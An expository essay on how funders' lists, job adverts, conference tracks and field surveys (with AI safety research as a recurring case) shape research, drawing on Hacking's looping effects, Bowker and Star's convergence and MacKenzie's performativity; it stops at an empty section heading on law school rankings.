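# How the classification of research changes the research it describes

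## Research classifications and the ways they can change research

A research classification is a set of named categories used to sort research or researchers for a practical purpose. Funders list the areas they will pay for, universities advertise posts in named fields, conferences divide their programmes into tracks, and survey writers divide a field into lines of work to help readers navigate it. Such categories are necessary because no funder or search committee can compare every project or researcher with every other.

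Researchers can read the categories used to classify their work, and their salaries may depend on them. A biologist who learns that a funder has money for another topic but not for hers has a reason to change topic or to describe her existing work differently. If enough researchers do either, the people who maintain the categories may revise them to fit the proposals they receive. Ian Hacking's theory of looping effects, Bowker and Star's account of classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), and the literature on performativity (the capacity of a description to help bring about what it describes) all bear on whether categories change research or only its names, and whether the categories then change in response.

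AI safety here means technical research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but people in the field disagree about what it includes. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys, mostly leaves out work on deliberate misuse of AI and on helping society withstand AI failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes both. A paper on patching software faster than attackers using AI can break it would therefore count as AI safety in the Consensus but not in the review. Whether lists like these are already changing the research they describe is an open question.

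### Four classifications and what they decide

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is an example of a funder's list. It was a targeted call, or request for proposals, which is a funding competition limited to topics the funder names. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, named 21 research areas and expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months. It starred eight favourites, put a dagger against three areas where it would set a high bar, and advised applicants considering more than one area to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star. Although the call was targeted, staff expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas. They gave priority to work inside them, so the list mostly affected how good an applicant's proposal had to be.

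The research categories named in a job advertisement can affect who gets hired. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) listed "security, privacy and safety for AI" as one of several kinds of expertise that candidates might bring. Candidates use wording like this to judge whether to apply, and a search committee can use it to judge who fits. An advertisement can also define the job more narrowly, as the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) did by naming the field in the job title.

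The conference track a paper is submitted to determines the standards by which reviewers accept or reject it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has three technical tracks for its February 2027 conference, including one on AI alignment, the problem of making the goals and actions of AI systems fit human values. Authors must choose between this track and the main one before they submit, and the organisers will not move a paper across afterwards (AAAI, 2026). Alignment reviewers judge, among other things, whether the paper addresses a problem central to building safe AI systems and whether its authors place it within the alignment literature. Someone with finished experiments on the robustness of chatbots could plausibly submit them to either track, but would probably want a different introduction and different citations for each.

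The *Shallow review* sorts about 800 links by research agenda, a line of work with shared aims or methods that usually spans several papers and groups. Its *Methodology* page says an agenda may also include "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". A paper can sit under several agendas at once. The review was meant to help new researchers learn what their options are. Its list allocates no resources, so any influence it has is on which groups a newcomer hears about first. That influence could be large or negligible, and it would be much harder to observe than a grant.

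Funders sometimes use "research agenda" in another sense, for a document that sets out the research they want. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) has "research agenda" in its subtitle, but it consists of the philanthropic funder's priority questions for the year, so in the terms used above it is a funder's list of areas. In the accompanying targeted call, Schmidt Sciences lists "Research Agenda Fit" first among its considerations for judging proposals, although applicants need not match any question word for word.

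### Relabelling, redirection, selection and revision

Suppose a plant scientist has spent ten years studying how crops cope with drought. She grows sorghum in pots, withholds water, measures how deep the roots go, and publishes papers with "drought tolerance" in the title. Then her main funder opens a category called "climate resilience".

She might respond by **relabelling**, which means describing the same work with a different category name. Her next application is about "root systems for climate-resilient sorghum", but the pots, the watering schedule and the measurements stay the same. This need not be dishonest, because climate change brings droughts and the new name may describe her work well. But the new name is not evidence that anyone is doing different research.

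Or she might change the work so that it falls under the category, which is **redirection**. She adds a heat treatment because the funder's text mentions heatwaves, drops a planned study of root genes, and finds a climate modeller to help her test varieties under the rainfall expected in 2050. She will now learn different things, and she will miss what the root gene study would have shown. Most real applications probably contain some relabelling and some redirection. Adding a single heat treatment to an otherwise unchanged plan is nearly all relabelling, and there is no sharp line between that and full redirection.

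She might also do nothing. Suppose the money goes to a group across town that has always worked on flood-tolerant rice and so already fits the category. That group hires two postdocs. Her laboratory shrinks, and when she retires, her department advertises for someone in climate resilience and appoints one of those postdocs. This is **selection**, a change in who gets the money, the job or the place on the programme, without any individual changing topic. After fifteen years, more of the field's research is on flooding and less is on drought, but if an interviewer asked the scientists in the field whether the category had altered their research, each could truthfully say no.

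In **revision**, the people who maintain a classification change it because the work sorted under it has changed. For example, after three rounds the funder's staff notice that two thirds of the applications concern drought, so they split "climate resilience" into "drought and heat" and "flooding and salt".

### One-way effects and loops

A category can change the research, its descriptions, or who does it. If the staff never revise their list, the effect runs only one way. In a loop, the change caused by the category leads the staff to revise the category, and researchers then face the revised version. A loop needs two causal links, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Someone who shows that scientists chase funding calls, or that funders update their lists to follow the science, has shown an effect in only one direction. To show a loop, they would have to find both in the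 same place, with the first leading to the second.

Lists also change for other reasons. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus grouped safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026, Casper and colleagues raised "societal resilience" to a fourth area because, they said, growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown prevention to be insufficient. Their explanation does not mention researchers having moved, so the change does not count as revision in the sense above. Repairing an incomplete list does not count either. In the comments under the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a researcher who had appeared the year before under "Social-instinct AGI" mentioned being absent from the new edition, and the authors restored the section.

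The 2025 edition comes closer. It replaced its top-level division, "control" versus "understanding", with "black-box" versus "white-box" (roughly, studying a model through its behaviour or through its internal workings). The *Methodology* page attributes this change to "shifts in the domain". The revision would be part of a loop only if the earlier headings had helped to cause those shifts, and there are many other possible causes, starting with the rapid changes in the models themselves at the time.

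A feedback loop can also change how research is labelled without changing the research itself. Suppose that every applicant to the climate resilience call only relabels their work. The staff expected 100 applications and receive 300. They conclude that the subject is growing rapidly, double its budget and divide it into subcategories. The next year's applicants reword their titles to match the subcategories. The categories and titles have changed in response to each other, but the sorghum experiments are the same as before. The funder would believe that it had built up a new field, and its records would seem to support that belief.

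### Why a count of papers settles little

The number of papers that carry a category's name is the easiest evidence to get about it, but that number can rise because people searched harder as well as because the field grew. The *Shallow review* contained about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. The *Methodology* page attributes the increase to both causes and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. If links had grown at that rate, 300 would have become 360, and the other 440 would have to come from harder searching and changes in what the authors chose to include. This estimate is rough, since links need not rise in step with the field, but the field's growth clearly accounts for the smaller part of the increase.

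Terminology can also distort counts of research. As part of the more thorough search, the authors systematically searched preprints for the word "alignment" and had to filter out papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated subject. They also noticed that some academics prefer the term "steerability". If those academics switched to "alignment" next year, the count of "alignment" papers would rise even without any new experiments.

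Suppose the count is accurate, and researchers described 40 papers as research on climate resilience in the year before the funder opened its category and 120 three years later. Any of the four responses could have produced the extra 80 papers.

| Response | What could lie behind the 80 extra papers | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Drought researchers publish what they would have published anyway, under the new name | Full texts: the methods and measurements match the same authors' earlier papers |
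| Redirection | Researchers write these papers in place of 80 others | Full texts and a record of the same people over time: their methods and subjects change after the call |
| Selection | Groups that already worked on resilience grow, and other groups shrink | A record of the same people over time: individuals keep their subjects, but the field's membership changes |
| Revision | The funder widens the category after flood engineers start applying, and its database now files their papers there too | Dated copies of the category's definition, with the reason for each change |

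Full texts are better evidence than titles and abstracts, because authors rewrite those first. But even a full text would show only the work the sorghum scientist did, not the root-gene study she gave up. To learn about that study, a researcher would need her earlier plans, her unsuccessful applications or an interview with her, and people don't always remember accurately why they chose a project.

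Following the same people has a different weakness. It can show that forty drought scientists moved towards heat and flooding after the call opened, but they might have moved anyway. A run of bad harvests could have pushed the whole subject in that direction and also prompted the funder to open the category. Separating the effect of the call from that of the harvests requires a comparison group of scientists who are as similar as possible but whom the category did not reach, such as sorghum researchers in a neighbouring country that had the same weather and no such call. If they moved towards resilience at the same pace, the call probably had little effect.

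Comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed a grant measures the effect of the money, but it misses any effect the category had on both groups before the grants were awarded. The unsuccessful applicants are an attractive comparison group because they closely resemble the winners and funders have their names on file. However, they also read the call, and many will have reworded or redesigned their projects in order to apply.

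## Hacking's looping effect and whether it applies to researchers

Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science, developed the idea of a looping effect from studies of people whom doctors and social scientists classify, such as psychiatric patients, abused children and the poor. His essay "Making Up People" (1986) describes how a new scientific classification can create a new way of being a person. "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995) describes how those people then alter the classification. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, quotes the central passage of the 1995 text, where Hacking writes that new ways of sorting people change how they see themselves and behave, that the classification must then be revised, and that the people change again, "loop upon loop".

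Hacking returned to the subject in 2006 with a second essay called "Making Up People", in the London Review of Books, and a lecture to the British Academy. *Kinds of People* (Hacking 2007) calls classified people "moving targets". Scientists treat them as a group with fixed properties, but studying the group changes it, so some of what the scientists learn goes out of date.

### Multiple personality

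Multiple personality was Hacking's first example of the whole process. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases of people who seemed to have several distinct personalities, or "alters". Doctors had discussed similar behaviour a century earlier and then largely forgotten it. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, and a growing number of unhappy people began to show the symptoms. At first these were the symptoms psychiatrists expected, with two or three personalities per patient, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then added the larger numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more alters as part of the treatment.

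The theory of what caused the disorder affected patients too. Psychiatrists came to believe that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patient had repressed. Television talk shows spread the idea, and patients who knew of it retrieved memories that fit it. Psychiatrists later renamed the diagnosis dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to arrive with a full set of separate personalities. According to Hacking, patients then stopped arriving with them.

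This story has both of the links that a loop needs, and the loop repeats. The rise to 17 is most open to doubt, because therapists were looking for alters and may have found more by looking harder. Hacking discusses the same problem with autism. An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and some later counts found about 60. Schools and doctors had become more alert, and the definition had widened to a spectrum, so the figures do not show that autism itself became more common. Counts of papers that carry a category's name have the same weakness. The doubt matters less for multiple personality, because the therapists' search for alters was one way the diagnosis changed patients.

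A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Hacking mentions an Ontario doctor who, when a patient announced that she had multiple personality, asked to see her health insurance card and said he was treating the person named on it and nobody else. Hacking thought that a patient convinced by this doctor would very probably become a different kind of person from one treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis. His judgement about what would have happened is plausible, but he offers no test of it.

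Hacking's main claim about the effect of the diagnosis was that multiple personality "was not a way to be a person" in 1955. Nobody then understood their own life in those terms, or dealt with friends, employers and counsellors on that basis, but by 1985 some people did. Hacking thought the looping effect worked through this change. His *London Review of Books* essay accepts that one could also say there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, but treats this as pointless to argue about, because believers will reply that the earlier cases went undiagnosed and sceptics will reply that there were no real cases in 1985 either. Both sides can accept his main claim.

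High-functioning autism, another of his examples, shows why the distinction is useful. There were surely people before 1950 whom doctors would now describe that way, so the diagnosis did not create the condition. But it became a way to be a person only after a few children diagnosed with autism grew up to have full or nearly full command of language, which changed experts' idea of autism. Adults who had never been diagnosed could then recognise themselves in the new description, and the class grew quickly.

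### The five elements and the end of "human kinds"

Hacking took from Nietzsche the idea that new names can be enough to create new things, but he objected that this sounds as if names work by magic. In *Kinds of People* he lists five elements that interact: the classification, the people classified, institutions, knowledge and experts. By institutions he mostly means organised bodies such as clinics and societies. Knowledge covers whatever experts and the public take to be true at the time, including beliefs that later prove badly mistaken. The supposed link between multiple personality and childhood abuse counted as knowledge in this sense, and belief in it changed patients whether or not it was correct.

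Hacking called the framework banal and meant it as a reminder to philosophers, himself included, who tend to write as if only words and the things they name were involved. He also expected the importance of each element to vary from case to case.

By then Hacking had given up the term "human kind", which he had modelled on "natural kind", the philosophers' term for a grouping that exists in nature, such as water or gold. He came to believe that there is no such thing as a natural kind, and so no such thing as a human kind either. He also dropped his later term "interactive kind", which he had used in 1999 for classifications that interact with the people they classify, as opposed to "indifferent" ones such as "quark". He still thought that this interaction happens, but no longer thought that the classifications involved form a distinct class.

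This simplifies questions about research categories. We can ask whether "climate resilience" and the researchers changed each other without settling whether the category is an interactive kind.

### How often do classifications loop?

Tsou accepts that multiple personality looped but thinks Hacking moved too quickly from the first half of the process to the second. In the first half, which Tsou calls "classificatory feedback", people change because of how others classify them. In the second, the classification changes in response. An HIV diagnosis can leave a patient stressed or stigmatised, but however patients react, doctors have no reason to change what "HIV" means or how they diagnose it. A loop occurs only if a significant number of people change in the same way and the change makes the existing classification wrong. Tsou thinks this is much rarer than Hacking implied and has to be established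 case by case.

Hacking could answer that he never said every classification loops, and Tsou grants that the claims in the 1995 paper were more qualified than those in the later work. Still, the distinction is a good one, and the requirement that people change in the same way is easy to overlook. If a thousand scientists each adjust their work slightly to suit a funder, but in different ways, the funder may have no reason to change its list.

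Feedback can also keep a classification as it is. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, points out that the debate about moving targets has trouble with cases in which people's responses stabilise the category. If patients had kept showing exactly two or three personalities, as their psychiatrists expected, the psychiatrists would have had no reason to revise that part of the diagnosis. For feedback to change a classification, the people classified have to differ from its description, as these patients did by showing more personalities than expected.

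### Are people different from dogs and marijuana?

Much of the philosophical debate is about whether looping happens only to people. Rachel Cooper argued in "Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds" (2004) that looping does not fundamentally distinguish people from other things. Both she and the philosopher James Bogen use marijuana as an example. After governments classified the plant as an illegal drug, growers began cultivating it in secret and bred much stronger strains. Tsou adds the second half of the loop, which is that botanists have had to revise their classification of cannabis to accommodate the new varieties. They still disagree over whether it is one species or several.

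The marijuana case is a weaker example of looping than it looks, because it involves two classifications. The legal category changed the plant, but the botanical category needed revising. To close the loop, the botanists' revision would have to change what growers or legislators do. Research categories could easily have the same gap. A funder's call might change what scientists study, and a reviewer might then redraw the headings in a survey of the field. The process would stop there unless scientists or funders acted on the new headings.

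*Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2010) gives a better example, the domestication of dogs. People distinguished tamer wolves from wilder ones, perhaps without putting it into words, and bred from the tamer ones. The descendants became so different that people needed a new category for them, and later categories for each breed, which guided further breeding. Sorting and breeding drive every step of this loop, although wolves may have started the process themselves by scavenging near settlements.

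Hacking had two replies to examples like these. The first was that words do nothing to a tuberculosis bacillus, because the vaccine kills it. Khalidi answers that words alone do nothing to patients either, and that patients change because of how doctors, families and officials treat them once they have the label. This seems right, and it agrees with Hacking's emphasis on institutions and experts. Hacking's second reply was that microbes do not know what people are doing to them. But he also included cases in which the people classified may know little about their classification. He thought that women refugees who speak no English could still acquire the characteristics of the group because others classify them that way, and that classifying an infant could produce a loop through the infant's family.

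Khalidi concludes that awareness of being classified mainly affects how quickly change happens. People who know how others classify them can respond within their own lifetimes, while breeding takes many generations. Cooper similarly argues that although only people respond to ideas, only bacteria respond to antibiotics, so Hacking would need to explain why the first difference matters more.

Allen (2021), in *Kinds behaving badly*, tries to supply that explanation. People can be wrong about whether they have the properties that go with their category, and they can fake those properties. Suppose people with a certain diagnosis are said to hate changes of routine. Alice has the diagnosis and does not mind such changes, but she believes she does because she has read that people like her do, so she organises her life to avoid them. She will behave differently from people who know they do not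 mind changes, and probably also from people who really do mind them. If enough people make Alice's mistake, experts may add their behaviour to the description of the disorder. By contrast, a 4 kg table behaves the same even if someone believes it weighs 5 kg.

Her main example of faking is the way some autistic people, especially girls, hide their traits in company. The most recent edition of the American diagnostic manual allows for symptoms that a person has learned to mask. Allen extends the point to a country that other governments label a rogue state and that starts acting like one because it is politically useful. Its behaviour may fit neither a real rogue state nor an ordinary country, and those governments might then adjust their idea of a rogue state to match.

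Allen's argument depends on people who fake a property, or are mistaken about having it, behaving differently from both those who have it and those who lack it. She cites evidence for this, including studies that found masking to be exhausting, but says the question needs more research. She shows that people can start a loop in ways that dogs cannot, and these may be the important ways when the people classified are researchers. She does not refute Khalidi's claim that dogs loop too.

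Laimann thinks both sides have concentrated on the wrong thing. Human categories are hard to study because their members change in ways that existing theory does not predict, not simply because they change. The boiling point of water changes with air pressure, but scientists can say by how much. Laimann explains the difficulty by treating many human categories as hybrids of a "base kind" and a social status. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's prize citation, *The BJPS Popper Prize 2020*, describes the base as biological or otherwise clear-cut, and the status as depending on the significance people give the category and how they treat its members.

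Schizophrenia shows why the status matters. As Laimann retells Hacking's account, doctors at first regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom, so patients reported it freely. About thirty years later, psychiatrists found it in all their patients and made it a major criterion for the diagnosis. Then schizophrenia became a diagnosis people wanted to avoid, so patients stopped reporting voices and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight. A doctor who knew everything about the patients' brains but nothing about the diagnosis's reputation could not have predicted this. The change in what patients told their doctors was enough to change the criteria, and the account leaves open whether their experiences changed at all.

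### Researchers as the people classified

Scientists appear in *Kinds of People* mostly as the experts who classify others. The lecture comes closest to classifying them in a remark about the MacArthur Foundation's awards, which the press calls genius prizes. Hacking had evaluated two nominees and suspected that both would shudder at the word "genius." Treating researchers as the people in the loop therefore extends his theory. Its five elements can be found in the case of the plant scientist whose funder opened a "climate resilience" category.

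| Element | Multiple personality | Research on climate resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The diagnosis | The funder's category |
| People | Unhappy people who receive the diagnosis | Scientists who apply under the category, or whose departments hire for it |
| Institutions | Clinics, a professional society, talk shows, weekend courses for therapists | The funder, universities, journals, conferences |
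| Knowledge | Beliefs about causes, symptoms and how common the disorder is | Beliefs about what counts as resilience research, which topics are growing and what reviewers want |
| Experts | Psychiatrists and therapists | Programme staff, reviewers and authors of field surveys, many of them scientists in the same field |

Filling in the table is a weak test of whether the framework applies, because a framework this general would suit almost any classification of people. The details are more informative.

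Researchers fit the theory best in that they are aware of their categories. A psychiatric patient may pick up the expected symptoms from a therapist without reading the criteria, whereas the plant scientist has the funder's text in front of her. If Khalidi is right that awareness mainly affects speed, researchers should respond fast, perhaps within a single round of applications. Selecting whom to fund or hire is more like breeding dogs, because the scientists it favours don't need to be aware of it and its effects may take a generation to show.

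Allen's two mechanisms also apply to researchers. A scientist who presents unchanged drought experiments as resilience research, when they have little to do with resilience, is faking a property. A scientist who recruits a climate modeller in the mistaken belief that reviewers insist on one is making Alice's mistake. If most applicants make that mistake, reviewers will see climate modellers on nearly every proposal and could start to treat them as a normal part of resilience research. The funder might then write modelling into the next call, although the original call did not ask for it, and that would be a real loop.

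Hacking's distinction between a condition and a way to be a person is also useful here, because a category can make up a new kind of researcher without producing any new research. The plant scientist was studying drought long before her funder named the category, so the category did not create that kind of research. But before it existed, nobody trained students as climate resilience researchers, advertised posts for them or introduced themselves as one. Ten years later people might do all three, even if every experiment were the same as before.

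Hacking argued that classifications open up new actions, because people act intentionally only under some description of what they are doing. Cooper replied with the example of a man living before language who bangs flints together to make music, not fire. Allen answers that the man is still classifying, because he must be able to tell the two outcomes apart even without words. Applying for a resilience grant is one of the new actions Hacking describes, since nobody could do it before the category existed. A scientist could always have added a heat treatment to a pot of sorghum, but the category gives her a reason to do it and perhaps the money. On this argument, new categories directly make possible new ways of presenting research, and they affect experiments mostly through incentives.

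Laimann's concept of a hybrid kind fits research categories well. The base is the scientist's work with her potted sorghum, and the status is what the label entitles her to. If the funder doubles its budget for climate resilience, the status changes immediately but the science doesn't. People will then enter the category for reasons that studying sorghum couldn't reveal, and some will leave when the funding ends.

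### Where the comparison breaks down

Many research classifications sort papers or projects, and a published paper, like a quark, does not react to its label. Only the author can respond, perhaps by writing the next paper differently. *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds* (Hauswald 2016) divides looping effects by what they affect, and its main types are individual-looping, category-looping and kind-looping. In the plant scientist's case, the individual changes if she redesigns her experiments, and the category changes if the funder rewrites its definition of climate resilience. The kind changes if the work under the label comes to have different typical methods and subjects, which can happen through selection alone.

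Hacking's looping effect can occur without a change in anyone's inner life. His benign example is set in the Persian Empire, where each people brought its characteristic goods to the king. He imagined craftsmen improving their wares from year to year and so changing the stereotype of their people. Scientists who adjust their proposals for a funder are more like those craftsmen than like psychiatric patients. But Hacking set such imperial classifications aside as largely a matter of power, because he was interested in classifications that belong to a science and aim at knowledge of the people classified. A funder's list does not normally aim at knowledge of scientists.

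**Researchers often choose their labels.** The plant scientist decides which box to tick, whereas a psychiatrist normally makes the diagnosis. But the woman in Ontario arrived with her own diagnosis, and reviewers can reject a scientist's choice of category. Because choosing a label is easy, researchers are more likely than most patients to respond by relabelling. Labels can also stop setting people apart once others adopt them. In Hacking's example, people who feared being called "square" tried to be "hip", and those who were already hip moved on. If everyone in plant science took up "climate resilience", the scientists who first used it to stand out would have a reason to find another name.

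Some categories are meant to steer research. A targeted funding call is meant to get certain work done, so the funder can turn down applicants who don't fit it. A diagnosis is meant to describe patients, so psychiatrists have a reason to change it when patients stop fitting it. A survey of a field is more like a diagnosis, because its author wants the headings to match the work. Calls would probably be better at changing researchers, since they carry money, and surveys would probably be quicker to change in response. This is a guess based on their purposes, and some funders readily revise their lists of topics. But if it is right, a complete loop will often need both, with funders using surveys to plan the next call.

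**Researchers commonly help classify research in their own fields.** Funders ask scientists to draft calls and review proposals, and scientists write the surveys of their fields. In the history of multiple personality, by contrast, experts and patients were mostly different people. Hacking knew of cases in which the people classified challenged this division. Gay pride won homosexuals control of their own classification, and some autistic people talked of becoming the experts on their condition. But he saw this as resistance, which came after others had done the classifying.

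A loop can run faster among researchers because the people who notice that the work has changed can also change the list of categories. This overlap can also produce something that only looks like a loop. Suppose a plant scientist on the funder's advisory panel already plans to work on flooding, gets "flood tolerance" added to the call, and moves into the subject a year later. Someone looking only at the dates would conclude that the category drew her to the subject, when her existing plans had shaped the category. To tell the difference, one would need to know what she intended before the panel met.

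## Convergence, performativity and a numerical model of feedback

Hacking's moving targets stop fitting the experts' description of them, but feedback can also make a description fit better. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied the social side of information systems, called this second effect convergence. It makes research categories hard to judge. If applications closely match a funder's categories, the funder may have described the field well, or researchers may have changed their work, or only their titles, to fit the categories.

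### Boxes, and what people do to fit them

Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do bureaucratic or scientific work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, give each item only one place, and have a place for everything. They had never found a working system that did all this and doubted that one could exist. Research classifications also fall short of the ideal; the agendas in the *Shallow review*, for example, overlap. Bowker and Star would still count the review as a classification, because they include anything that people consistently call a classification system and treat as one.

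The number of categories in a classification often has little to do with the things being classified. The first international list of diseases had about 200 entries because that was how many would fit on a census sheet. Money can also affect the number. Doctors dealing with one American health insurer wanted fine categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while hospital administrators wanted broad ones that were quicker to process. A scientist who asks a funder to list her speciality under its own heading may also have a financial motive.

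Bowker and Star first describe convergence as a process that changes the world until the classification system's description of it becomes true. Suppose doctors classify every disease by its physical signs, record only those signs and offer only physical treatments. Schizophrenia can then only be a chemical imbalance in the brain, because nobody collects information that could suggest anything else. A funder could do something similar by asking its climate resilience projects to report only crop yields after heat or drought. After ten years, its records would show that resilience research is about yields.

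In this example, the description stays the same and everything else adjusts to it. Star, Bowker and Neumann (1997), in *Transparency At Different Levels of Scale*, define convergence as a double process in which a community and its information tools adapt to each other. This is the relevant sense here because each side affects the other, as in a feedback loop. But in convergence, the adjustments on both sides reduce the mismatch, so there may be less and less to correct.

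Some examples in *Sorting Things Out* are close to what this report calls redirection. Once a film has an X rating, its director has a strong incentive to make it properly X-rated. Another example is nearly pure relabelling. An academic friend of the authors could get several free therapy sessions a year on her insurance, and each year she and her psychoanalyst discussed what diagnosis to write on the form. It had to sound serious and long-lasting without harming her if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive because they thought an academic would never suffer for that label.

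The label was chosen for the insurer, but Bowker and Star report that psychoanalysts also use the official diagnostic categories as shorthand when talking to each other, even though psychoanalytic theory rejects the thinking behind them. So a name that people adopt for money can enter their professional conversation. The anecdote doesn't show whether it then changes how they treat patients.

Convergence can also collapse when a category is dropped. When doctors stopped diagnosing hysteria, patients who would have received that label received many other diagnoses instead, and no longer had a reason to see the same doctors or to learn from each other how a hysteric behaves. If a funder dropped "climate resilience", the drought and flood scientists it had brought together might disperse just as quickly.

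### The classification of nursing

Nurses are a useful comparison for researchers because some nurses wanted a classification of their work and built it themselves. Hospitals had usually included nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse protested, "I am not a bed!" A group at the University of Iowa led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek therefore set out to list everything nurses do, and the list became the Nursing Interventions Classification.

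The original list had 336 interventions, each with a label, a definition, a set of activities and background reading. "Cough Enhancement", for example, covers activities that help a patient's breathing. The list also included work that is much harder to specify, such as managing a patient's mood and using humour. Bowker and Star ask whether sarcasm counts as humour and how a hospital would pay for humour.

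Nurses could get this work into hospital records by naming it. The Iowa group expected that hospitals could then work out what nursing cost, and that researchers could compare the same intervention across hospitals and test whether it helped. Nursing would have a better claim to funding and to the status of a science.

In return, nurses would have to work and keep records in ways that suited the list. According to Star and colleagues, researchers can compare results only if an intervention means the same thing in every hospital, so nurses would need to carry it out the same way. Students would learn the categories in class. Nurses would also have to describe their work in language that doctors and administrators accepted. One of the Iowa developers said in 1993 that other professionals practically laughed nurses out of the hall when they used terms from an earlier classification of nursing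 diagnoses.

The Iowa group went ahead with its list knowing that the level of detail was a problem. A vague list would be useless for costing, but a precise one would let managers watch nurses more closely, split the job into small parts and give the supposedly unskilled tasks to lower-paid staff.

The list clearly changed in response to nurses, who tried out categories at work and proposed new ones, and the group added more than 50 interventions after 1992. There is weaker evidence for the other half of the convergence, that nursing changed in response to the list. Bowker and Star attended the group's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses, which is a good way to learn what the designers wanted. But Star and colleagues mostly describe changes on the wards as things that will happen once the classification succeeds, and they do not compare wards before and after.

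Such a comparison would need evidence from outside the records, because a hospital's database would look much the same whether a nurse had relabelled her work or redirected it. She relabels it if she has always helped patients to cough and now enters this as "Cough Enhancement". She redirects it if she spends less time chatting to a lonely patient because she can't find a code for it.

Historians have made a bolder claim about national censuses. Bowker (2002), in *The New Knowledge Economy and Science and Technology Policy*, draws on work by Alain Desrosières and Laurent Thévenot on how the French, German and British censuses classified professional jobs. Early in the nineteenth century, the differences between the three systems had little effect. By the end of the century, governments had built programmes around the classifications, and "people became more and more like their categories".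 Star and colleagues add that trade unions organised around the categories and that researchers used them to study things like stress. This makes it hard to compare how stress is distributed in France and England, because each country's figures are already sorted into its own groups. But the three countries also differed in many other ways that could have shaped their professions over a century.

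### Does a name in a database attract research?

Biologists rely on databases that combine records from many disciplines. Bowker (2000), in *Biodiversity Datadiversity*, argues that people who merge such databases build values into them, both in the individual fields and in larger choices about how to organise knowledge, and that these values are relatively hard to remove. His argument leads to the claim that scientists go on to study what they have already named and counted. They can look up a named species, map its range and cite earlier work on it, whereas they must first describe an organism that has no entry. Studies of the named species then add more records, and the species in the database come to seem like the whole of nature.

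Baker (2001), in *Good Read*, a short notice of the article for other ecologists, highlights the article's contrast between well-counted large animals and undervalued microscopic life. Slota and Bowker (2015), in *On the value of 'useless data'*, found a similar imbalance in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that pools records of where people have observed or collected species. At the time, it had over 500 million records but little data on microbes, although microbes and ocean life account for the vast majority of species. Most of its data came from Western Europe, North America and Australia.

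Some of the gaps came from data checks and formatting requirements. To catch typing errors, the system rejected any record located exactly on the equator or more than a certain distance from a coastline, and the coastline rule removed real observations of ocean life along with the mistakes. Contributors also had to convert their data to a standard format, sometimes reorganising it completely, which small teams often lacked the resources to do. This selected for better-resourced teams, whose data formed the picture of the world that everyone else used.

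These findings support the first half of Bowker's argument, that the databases give a lopsided picture, but they do not show that the lopsidedness influences later research. Scientists and amateurs have long preferred birds to bacteria, and a database that pools their records would be full of birds even if nobody consulted it when choosing a project. To separate the two explanations, a study could compare groups of organisms that had attracted equally little research but entered the database years apart for an unrelated reason, such as a museum's scanning schedule. It would test whether research grew faster on the groups that entered earlier. Bowker's mechanism is plausible, and my guess is that such a study would find some effect.

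### Four kinds of performativity

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, developed terms for how much a description changes what it describes. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) he studied the theory of options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a method for pricing them in 1973. An options exchange opened in Chicago that year, and at first its prices often differed substantially from the theoretical ones. Traders began using the theory, and over the next several years prices moved much closer to its predictions.

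MacKenzie uses the term **generic performativity** for any use of a piece of economics by people in the economy. If that use affects what happens, he calls it **effective performativity**. If the effect is to make the economy more like the theory, he calls it **"Barnesian" performativity**, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. In **counterperformativity**, using the theory makes the economy less like it.

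He gives portfolio insurance as a possible example of counterperformativity. In this strategy, derived from option theory, investors protect themselves by selling as prices fall. In the crash of October 1987, many of them tried to sell at once. This may have helped cause the kind of sudden plunge that would practically never happen if the theory's assumptions held. Afterwards, option prices departed from the original model in a lasting way.

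All four kinds could occur with the "climate resilience" category from the earlier examples.

| Kind | What it could look like with a research category |
|---|---|
| Generic | Staff use "climate resilience" to sort applications into piles. The same projects would have won anyway. |
| Effective | The resilience pile goes to a panel with no geneticists, which turns down more projects on root genes. The category has changed what gets funded, but the field is no closer to the funder's description of it. |
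| Barnesian | The funder describes resilience research as a collaboration between plant scientists and climate modellers. Few such teams exist. Applicants form them because of the description, and five years later it is accurate. |
| Counterperformative | The funder describes resilience as a neglected subject and reserves money for it. So many people apply that it becomes one of the most crowded subjects in plant science. |

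Barnesian performativity is hard to distinguish from a description that was already right, or that came true for another reason. It helps that MacKenzie had prices from before traders widely used the theory, but trading also became cheaper over the same period, which alone would have brought prices closer to the theory. With research categories, a description can also come true of the applications but not of the research, for example if scientists name modellers on their applications and never speak to them again. Someone who read only the applications would call this Barnesian performativity, and would have to visit the laboratories to find out that it wasn't.

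### What law schools did about their rankings

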